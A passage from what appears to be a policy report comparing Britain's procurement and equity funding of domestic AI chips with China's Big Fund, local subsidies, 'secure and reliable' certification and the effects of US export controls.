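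Ministers told the House of Commons that they choose suppliers on value for money, security and performance, not nationality (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This was in a written answer on AI computing generally, published the same day as the plan. The scheme therefore appears to guarantee British companies nothing, although some news reports in July described it as a fund for buying from them.

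An explicit rule reserving the chip money for British designers would be awkward because Britain belongs to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which generally requires governments to treat bidders from other member countries equally. The agreement has an exception for national security, and UKRI's decision on the Edinburgh computer suggests that ministers are willing to use such exceptions. The most defensible way to reserve the money would be to treat the chips as a security purchase and write security requirements to match.

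A British winner would also have to make its chips abroad, at least if it needs the newest technology. The UK government acknowledges in the plan that leading-edge manufacturing is "concentrated globally" and does not intend to copy the whole supply chain. It proposes to help companies reach foreign foundries through a network of trusted partners. Narayan accepted in July that Britain's manufacturing base was limited and pointed to its strength in design. This spending can keep engineers and profits in Britain, but a British designer that used TSMC would be as exposed to a blockade of Taiwan as Nvidia is.

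Domestic design has some security value. The designer is the most dangerous insider in NIST's ranking of conspiracies, and British officials could vet a designer in Bristol more easily than one in California. But they would have to require vetting, and the commitment's published terms do not include it.

### Shares in Olix and Fractile

The government also buys shares through the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million state venture fund that gives priority to computing. The fund's stake in Olix, announced on 30 July, was its fifth equity investment. Olix, which James Dacombe founded in 2024, is developing a family of chips that each handle one part of running a model. The company had already raised $220 million when the fund joined a further round, which the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) describes only as "nine-figure".

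On 11 November the fund and the state-owned British Business Bank joined a funding round of over £500 million for Fractile, alongside private investors including CapitalG and Lightspeed. The fund does not disclose individual amounts, but the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* gives the fund's typical investment as £1 million to £10 million. At Fractile's valuation, £10 million buys at most 0.2 percent of the company, though the bank may have invested more than that.

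A holding of that size gives the state almost no say over where Fractile makes its chips, who else buys them or how well they resist tampering. The state's contribution to a £500 million round is also too small to have decided whether the company could raise the money. The fund requires a company to have a meaningful presence in Britain, which can mean its founders, its headquarters or much of its staff, but this doesn't prevent a foreign sale. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is a better safeguard, since ministers can use it to block takeovers in sensitive fields whether or not the state owns shares.

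The government's stakes in the companies create a possible conflict of interest, because it will also choose who wins the chip contracts. The financial motive is weak, since a contract that added £500 million to Fractile's value would add only £1 million to the value of a 0.2 percent holding. The political motive is stronger, because ministers have publicly praised both companies and would be embarrassed if either lost to an American bidder. Publishing the benchmark and the test results would largely address suspicions of favouritism.

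### Making security the test

The public documents set security rules for the building that will host the chips. The department wants the host site to hold ISO 27001, an international certificate for managing information security, and Cyber Essentials Plus, a British certificate of basic defences against hacking. It also wants the host to meet a stricter government framework that covers access, monitoring, staff training and incident response. A host without the two certificates may offer a credible plan to obtain them by December 2028, although the first chips should be running early that year. Meeting these rules would not show whether somebody had altered a chip at the factory or could read a model's weights from it.

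The government has said that procurement can set expectations for security, and the confidential tender documents may mention it. But the published test rewards speed, which rich private buyers already pay for. Tamper resistance is more like the pneumococcal vaccine, because it is useful to society in ways that ordinary customers will not pay for. An advance commitment should do more good for tamper resistance than for speed.

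In 2024, CNAS proposed a commitment of this kind, which would promise chipmakers access to export markets if they build in security features. Those markets can be worth billions of dollars a year to a company like Nvidia, so the promise could influence a design that £150 million would not.

The proposal's weakness is that companies may not trust a promise of easier exports. A purchase contract is enforceable in court, whereas a later administration can change export rules for unrelated reasons. The AI Diffusion Framework, for example, lasted only four months. A company could spend three years hardening a chip and then suddenly lose its reward. Britain could make only a modest version of the offer, because it controls exports of far fewer advanced chips than the United States. Its export control office already advises British chip designers on licences and could promise quicker decisions for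 hardened products.

If the government required chips to pass a security test, its order would need to be big enough to cover the extra design work. At $30,000 an accelerator, £150 million buys about 6,900. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing guarantee processors and enclosures would cost $10 million to $100 million, which would add between $1,450 and $14,500 to the price of each chip, or 5 to 48 percent. Spread over the full £400 million for specialised chips, the increase would be 2 to 18 percent. A government could reasonably pay the lower end of that range, but might be reluctant to pay the upper end unless other buyers wanted the same features.

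Testing a chip's security would be harder than testing its speed. Engineers can measure speed in a day, but to judge security they have to hire skilled people to attack the chip, and a failed attack may mean only that the attackers ran out of time. Under the contract, the government could withhold part of the price until independent attackers had worked on the chips for a year. Bidders would need to know the attackers' budget and access in advance, because a chip that withstands a thief with an hour in the server room may not withstand a laboratory that has a month to attack it.

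Britain can still set security requirements for its £250 million purchase of AI chips, which should enter service in the financial year 2029–30. Petrie and Aarne estimated that building security features into leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, so officials would have to publish a standard in 2027 to give most bidders time to meet it.

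## China's state funding of domestic AI chips

China has invested state capital in chipmaking since 2014, on a far larger scale than Britain. It now also steers public buyers, and to some extent private ones, towards the chips this capital helped produce. Chinese companies supply about half of the AI accelerators sold in China. Subsidies contributed to that share, as did trade barriers imposed by both Washington and Beijing.

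### The Big Fund

The largest investor is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It has three phases, each with its own capital. The sums below come from Fortune (2024), and the purchases come from TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) and an earlier TrendForce article (2025).

| Phase | Began | Capital | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|---|
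| I | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) | Chip factories (60–70 percent of the money), with about 1 percent each for equipment and materials |
| II | 2019 | 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) | More factories, memory makers and suppliers |
| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Advanced packaging, equipment and materials, AI chips |

The third phase alone is bigger than the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for factories. Of its 19 shareholders, the finance ministry paid about 60 billion yuan for 17.4 percent, according to Law.asia, and the investment arm of the China Development Bank holds 10.5 percent. Six state-owned commercial banks joined for the first time and put in 114 billion yuan, a third of the total. The fund is therefore partly a way to direct bank money into chips, and the state would bear much of any loss, both as a direct investor and as the banks' main owner.

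The Big Fund buys shares, usually a minority stake, and sells them later. For example, it helped pay for the Beijing factory of SMIC, China's largest foundry, by taking a stake in the subsidiary that runs it. In June 2026 SMIC issued 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion), to the subsidiary's five outside shareholders in exchange for their 49 percent. The swap made the fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). SMIC gained full ownership of the factory without spending cash, and the fund can eventually sell its new shares on a stock exchange.

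Phase I of the Big Fund is now selling its holdings. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, which summarises the Chinese magazine Caixin, lists five companies in which the fund has recently reduced its stake or plans to. Caixin's conclusion that a decade of subsidy was ending seems premature, because the largest phase has barely started to spend.

The published deals of phase III are small. It paid 300 million yuan for 31.6 percent of a company that owns designs for image and display processing, and 450 million yuan for a stake in Tuojing Jianke, which makes machines for bonding stacked memory chips. Together they equal about 0.2 percent of the phase's capital. Its AI chip investments include YunSilicon, which makes chips that connect accelerators, and two designers of AI processors. They do not include Huawei, the leading Chinese accelerator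 company, because Huawei is owned by its employees and does not sell shares to outsiders. The fund helps Huawei indirectly through SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips.

The fund may also be moving into software. In May 2026 it was in talks to lead the first outside investment in the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, at a valuation of about $45 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*. If a model developer tunes its software to Huawei's chips, other companies have a reason to buy them.

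### Cities, tax relief and cheap power

Local governments invest in the same way. In 2016 the city of Hefei put 10 million yuan into CXMT, a memory start-up with no products or customers. CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in the summer of 2026, according to City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*. The article argues that China's advantage is now its way of investing, because a city that owns shares can reinvest its gains in the next company. Hefei is the most favorable example, so a fair test of this view would also count the cities whose companies failed.

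Shanghai invests through funds run by other investors. In January 2026 it chose 17 privately or publicly managed funds and planned to put 4.71 billion yuan into them, about a fifth of their combined 22.89 billion, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Only four of the funds specialise in chips, while six specialise in AI and seven in medicine.

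A national policy from 2020 exempts factories that make chips at 28 nanometres or below from corporate income tax for ten years, provided they will operate for at least 15 years. The normal rate is 25 percent, so a factory with an annual profit of 4 billion yuan saves 1 billion yuan a year. A factory that loses money saves nothing, which is one reason equity funding matters more in the early years.

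In late 2025, provinces with many data centres, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, reportedly began to cut electricity bills by up to half for operators that used domestic chips. Large technology companies had complained about the cost of powering Chinese accelerators, which needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. With a 50 percent discount, a chip that uses 40 percent more electricity than the H20 costs 30 percent less to power than an H20 at the full rate.

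The savings are modest, however. A 600-watt accelerator that runs all year uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, so a subsidy of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save the operator about 2,100 yuan, or $310. That is too little to pay engineers to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips.

### Buyers by instruction

The Chinese government also influences what customers buy. Its oldest tool is a programme called Xinchuang, which replaces foreign hardware and software in government offices and state-owned companies. The programme began with processors, operating systems and databases, and in December 2025 officials added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to its purchasing list. In May 2026 two state evaluation centres certified nine AI chips as "secure and reliable", the first time they had given such chips a separate category. The nine came from seven companies, including Huawei, Alibaba and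 Moore Threads, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. In practice, state buyers use the certificates as a catalogue.

Companies apply for the security evaluation voluntarily, and the evaluators aim to finish within 90 working days. Certificates last three years. All nine AI chips that passed got Level I, the lowest of three grades, according to *大陸9款國產AI晶片通過安全測評 寒武紀未在列*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Cambricon was not on the list, but it may not have applied. By September, Huawei's newer Ascend 950 had Level II. No AI chip has reached Level III, though Huawei's server processor and two processors from the Chinese company Loongson have.

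In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Chinese regulators had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would judge the others case by case. Thubron, in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*, adds that most Chinese data centres have had some state funding, so the rule could cover much of the market. But the sources did not know whether it applied in every province. James, in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, report claims*, notes that the government had not published a directive.

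In June 2026 China's planning agency was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres, with at least 80 percent of the technology from domestic suppliers. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*, citing Bloomberg, says government bonds and state funds would pay for most of it. The total is nearly three times the combined capital of the Big Fund's three phases, though some of the money would go to buildings and other equipment. Unlike an advance market commitment, the plan as reported reserves a share for domestic suppliers but sets no standard that their chips must meet.

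### What "secure" means in this policy

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a slower accelerator that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. American legislators had recently proposed that exported AI chips should report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or a remote off switch, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. State media also called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment.

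The complaint had some basis. Western researchers recommend proof of location, among other hardware-enabled mechanisms, and a Chinese buyer has reason to worry about a chip that a foreign government can query or restrict. But the accusation also helped Chinese competitors, so the regulator would have had the same commercial reason to make it even if the H20 were safe.

According to the Chinese industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026), the planning agency's spokesperson, Li Chao, described its approach to AI as "secure and controllable" at a press conference in May 2026. Li said the agency was guiding Chinese model developers to adapt to Chinese chips so that the technology stayed "autonomous and controllable". "Controllable" here mainly means that no foreign government can cut off the supply.

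The certification criteria fit this meaning. According to *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (陶, 2026), a review in the Chinese trade press, evaluators consider whether the key steps of design and production take place in China, whether the company has the rights to its technology and can keep supplying the chip, whether it discloses known risks, and how it maintains the product after sale. The review suggests that processors based on licensed American technology may struggle to reach Level III under these criteria.

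These criteria barely cover tampering. A chip could meet them and still let a thief with a microscope extract its keys, or run altered software undetected. Published summaries do not mention attempts to break into the chips, though one of the two centres specialises in state secrets and may run such tests privately. The American Trusted Supplier scheme at least vets the people who handle a chip, whereas Chinese certification seems to rest on the assumption that a domestic workforce is safe.

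A chip's product name may not even show whether it was made in China. TSMC made the first version of Huawei's Ascend 910, which is on the May list, until American sanctions stopped it in 2020. SMIC makes the later versions. In 2024, analysts also found TSMC silicon in a newer Ascend chip, apparently because another Chinese company had ordered it on Huawei's behalf.

### Output, performance and yield

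The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives the most recent sales figures, which come from the research company IDC and cover January to June 2026.

| Company | Share of AI accelerators shipped in China, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34 percent (678,000 chips) |
| Huawei | 28 percent (572,000) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7 percent |
| Cambricon | 5 percent |
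| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4 percent |
| Hygon | 3 percent |
| Others | 19 percent |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent in a year, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. IDC did not say whether it had counted smuggled chips. If it had, that would help explain why Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share at zero in May.

TrendForce's forecast was much more favourable to Chinese companies, which it expected to supply nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's count. China bought about 4 million accelerators in 2025, and IDC expects 19 percent growth in 2026. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing after June, its 678,000 chips would be about 14 percent of the 2026 total. TrendForce and IDC may be counting different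 chips, but IDC's figure at least records actual sales.

Chip counts also overstate Chinese companies' output, because their chips are less powerful. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, went on sale in March 2026 on a card with 112 gigabytes of memory. Huawei claims it has 2.87 times the computing power of Nvidia's H20, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為Atlas 350加速卡亮相*. Nvidia's H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, so the new chip would be about half as powerful as the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's latest. This rough comparison probably favors Huawei, because its figure seems to rely on a compressed number format that the H20 does not support.

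By the same figures, the card draws about 1.5 times as much power as the H20 but does almost twice as much work per watt. If that holds in real data centres, the provinces no longer need to compensate users of Huawei's newest chip for wasted electricity.

SMIC makes the 950PR on a process roughly equivalent to 7 nanometres. American and Dutch export controls prevent SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes with older machines. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce a fault. In early 2025 press reports put the yield of Huawei's AI chips near 40 percent, double that of a year earlier. At that yield, a wafer with room for 65 large chips produces 26 good ones, so each good chip must cover the cost of making two and a half. No reliable newer figure seems to be public, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion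 in AI chip revenue* reported in May 2026 that SMIC still got far fewer good chips from a wafer than TSMC.

Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 950PR chips in 2026 and expected demand to exceed supply. Huawei forecast $12 billion in AI chip revenue, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The other designers on the certified list have to share SMIC's remaining capacity, and SMIC used over 93 percent of its capacity in 2025. SMIC plans to raise its output of 7- and 5-nanometre wafers fivefold within two years, to 100,000 a month.

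That expansion needs chipmaking equipment, but Phase I of the Big Fund spent about 1 percent of its money on it, or roughly 1.4 billion yuan. Chinese factories could still buy most of what they needed abroad at the time. In hindsight, the fund should have spent more. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a research institute in Beijing, named lithography machines, design software and high-end materials as the industry's weak points in Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, published in September 2026.

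Memory is a further constraint. Huawei said in 2025 that the 950 series would use Huawei-designed high-bandwidth memory, but did not name the factory that would make it. CXMT, in which phase II owns about 8.7 percent, is trying to make high-bandwidth memory, and Tuojing Jianke makes bonding machines intended for stacking it. Until China produces this memory in volume, Chinese accelerators with domestic processors may still depend on foreign memory stockpiled before the December 2024 export controls.

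### Wuhan and the corruption cases

The worst failure was Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, founded in Wuhan in 2017. It planned to spend about 128 billion yuan, nearly as much as all of phase I, on a factory for 14- and 7-nanometre chips. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive, and bought an advanced Dutch lithography machine, which it then pledged to a bank as security for a loan. By 2020 the company could not pay its builders. The district government, already a minority shareholder, took it over that November, and the company dismissed its staff early in 2021 without having sold a chip.

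Wuhan's case shows a limit of the shareholding approach that Hefei also used. Both cities owned shares, so both had a reason to want their company to succeed, but owning shares did not give Wuhan's officials the expertise to judge whether a new company could make 7-nanometre chips. Milestone payments like those in American grants would probably have exposed the problem sooner.

From July 2022, investigators detained several Big Fund executives on suspicion of corruption, including Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, the former president of the company that managed its investments. China Policy reports that both are still awaiting trial. A fund that buys shares in unlisted companies at negotiated prices is vulnerable to bribery because outsiders cannot tell whether a price is fair. Caixin Global (2024) described phase III of the fund as a reset after the investigations. Investors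 interviewed by Caixin expect it to be more cautious, which may also explain why its known deals are small.

### Subsidy or export controls

The Big Fund had been investing for eight years when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Subsidies alone had not by then produced a serious competitor to Nvidia, which once held over 90 percent of the Chinese market. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Nvidia still held 66 percent in 2024. Huawei's rapid growth came later, as Nvidia's chips became harder to buy legally.

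Since August 2025, Beijing itself has raised much of the barrier to Nvidia sales in China. It effectively blocked the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale. When Washington approved the H200 in January 2026, Chinese officials told companies not to buy it unless necessary and told customs agents to keep it out, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each. Those orders total about $54 billion, over two and a half times what the country spent on AI chips in 2025. Buyers often order more than they need in a shortage, but even a quarter of those orders would show a strong preference for Nvidia.

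Bernstein's forecasts give an idea of how much Huawei gains from China keeping out Nvidia's H200. ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов* reports that Bernstein expected Huawei to take 55 to 60 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2026 if the H200 stayed out and 45 to 48 percent if China let it in. The difference of 7 to 15 percentage points is large, but Huawei would keep most of its share even with the H200 on sale. The forecast does not cover a market open to Nvidia's best chips, where Huawei would presumably do much worse.

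American controls have given Huawei customers, but they have also held Chinese chipmakers back by denying them lithography machines and foreign memory. SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips when those customers arrived partly because the state had paid for factories that private investors would have considered too risky. Without those factories, the controls would probably have left Chinese companies relying on smuggled chips and computers rented abroad.

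Many Chinese companies still rely on Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow into China, and on overseas data centres. In October 2026 a rack of Nvidia's B300 accelerators reportedly sold in China for about $2.8 million, against $600,000 elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that overseas data centres could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts that access. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. The rule will send more customers to Huawei, but the SMIC factories that make Huawei's Ascend chips are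 already nearly full, so in the short run it is more likely to raise the chips' price than to increase production.
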